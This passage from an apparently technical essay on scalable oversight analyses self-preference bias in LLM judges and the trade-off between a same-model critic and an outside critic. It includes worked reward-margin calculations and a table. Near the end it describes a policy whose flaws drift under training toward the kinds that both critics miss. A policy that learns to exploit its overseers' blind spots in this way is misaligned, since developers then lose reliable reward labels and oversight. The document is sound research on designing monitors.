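Researchers have also studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Earlier work linked it to models' ability to recognise their own text, according to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). But a judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with independent judgments of quality. Much of the apparent bias disappears under such controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure of the right verdict. Some of the bias still seems to be real, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation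 of Large Language Models* (2026) found it on programming problems even after matching answers by how predictable their wording was to the judge.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that judges scored an answer higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Self-preference vanished when judges didn't know who had written the answer. Developers can easily remove such labels, so a debate should hide which model wrote the answer and which wrote the critique. Hiding this won't stop a judge from accepting mistakes that it would have made itself.

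Similarity also limits what a policy can learn from another model's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the larger model started at 75.1% accuracy, the smaller model was 4.1 points above that after training on the task, and the larger model finished 7.4 points above where it started. The larger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from the smaller model's. This trend was weaker but still present after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy. They note that this is a correlation and leave debate to future work, but it suggests that a stronger model can learn from an outside one.

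### Strength against independence

A developer may have to choose between a capable critic that shares the policy's blind spots and a less capable one that doesn't. Suppose that on flawed answers from a variety of models, a same-model critic finds 60% of the flaws and an outside critic finds 50%. On the policy's own flawed answers, the same-model critic finds only 30% and the outside critic finds 50%. With the earlier values (a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.9), the reward margin is 0.4 + 0.4f, where f is the share of the policy's flaws that the critic finds. The margin is 0.52 with the same-model critic and 0.60 with the outside critic, so the outside critic produces better labels even though it finds fewer flaws across a variety of models.

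Using both critics should help further. If they find flaws independently, the share that at least one of them finds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the margin is 0.66. In general, if r is the correlation between the flaws that they find, their combined recall is

f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − r√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

which here is 0.65 − 0.23r. The correlation can't exceed 0.65 in this example. At that value, the outside critic already finds everything that the same-model critic finds, and the second critic adds nothing.

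Two critics also raise more false objections than one. The last column of the table assumes that each critic independently attacks 10% of correct answers, and that an attack lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 0.9 to 0.5, as in the earlier example.

| Critics | Combined recall | Margin | Margin with false objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model only | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Outside only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
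| Both, independent (r = 0) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Both, as correlated as Song's reviewers (r = 0.31) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Both, fully overlapping (r = 0.65) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

At the correlation in Song's experiment, overlap cancels about half of the second critic's benefit, and false objections cancel the rest. Like a single critic, a second one helps only if the extra flaws it exposes outweigh its false objections, and that condition can easily fail. In Dong's measurements, pooling twenty readings by models from three families raised recall on general programs from 30.0% to 48.2%, but false flags rose from 16.0% to 36.0%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 12.

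The outside critic's advantage is larger when the judge is related to the policy. If such a judge accepts 80% of the flaws the critic misses, instead of 50%, the margin is 0.31 with the same-model critic and 0.45 with the outside one. But an outside critic that is too weak has no advantage over the judge, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate didn't help in that case.

Training also changes these numbers, so critics that start out independent may not stay independent. If the two critics are independent at the start, both miss the same 350 of every 1,000 flawed answers, and the policy earns the most reward for flaws of that kind. If its flaws drift until both critics miss 700 of every 1,000, combined recall falls to 0.30 and the margin to 0.52, no better than the same-model critic alone at the start.

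A developer can't tell from each critic's recall how often the critics catch the same flawed answers. If one critic has a recall of 0.3 and another 0.5, their combined recall could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. To measure it, the developer has to count the flawed answers in which at least one critic finds a real flaw.
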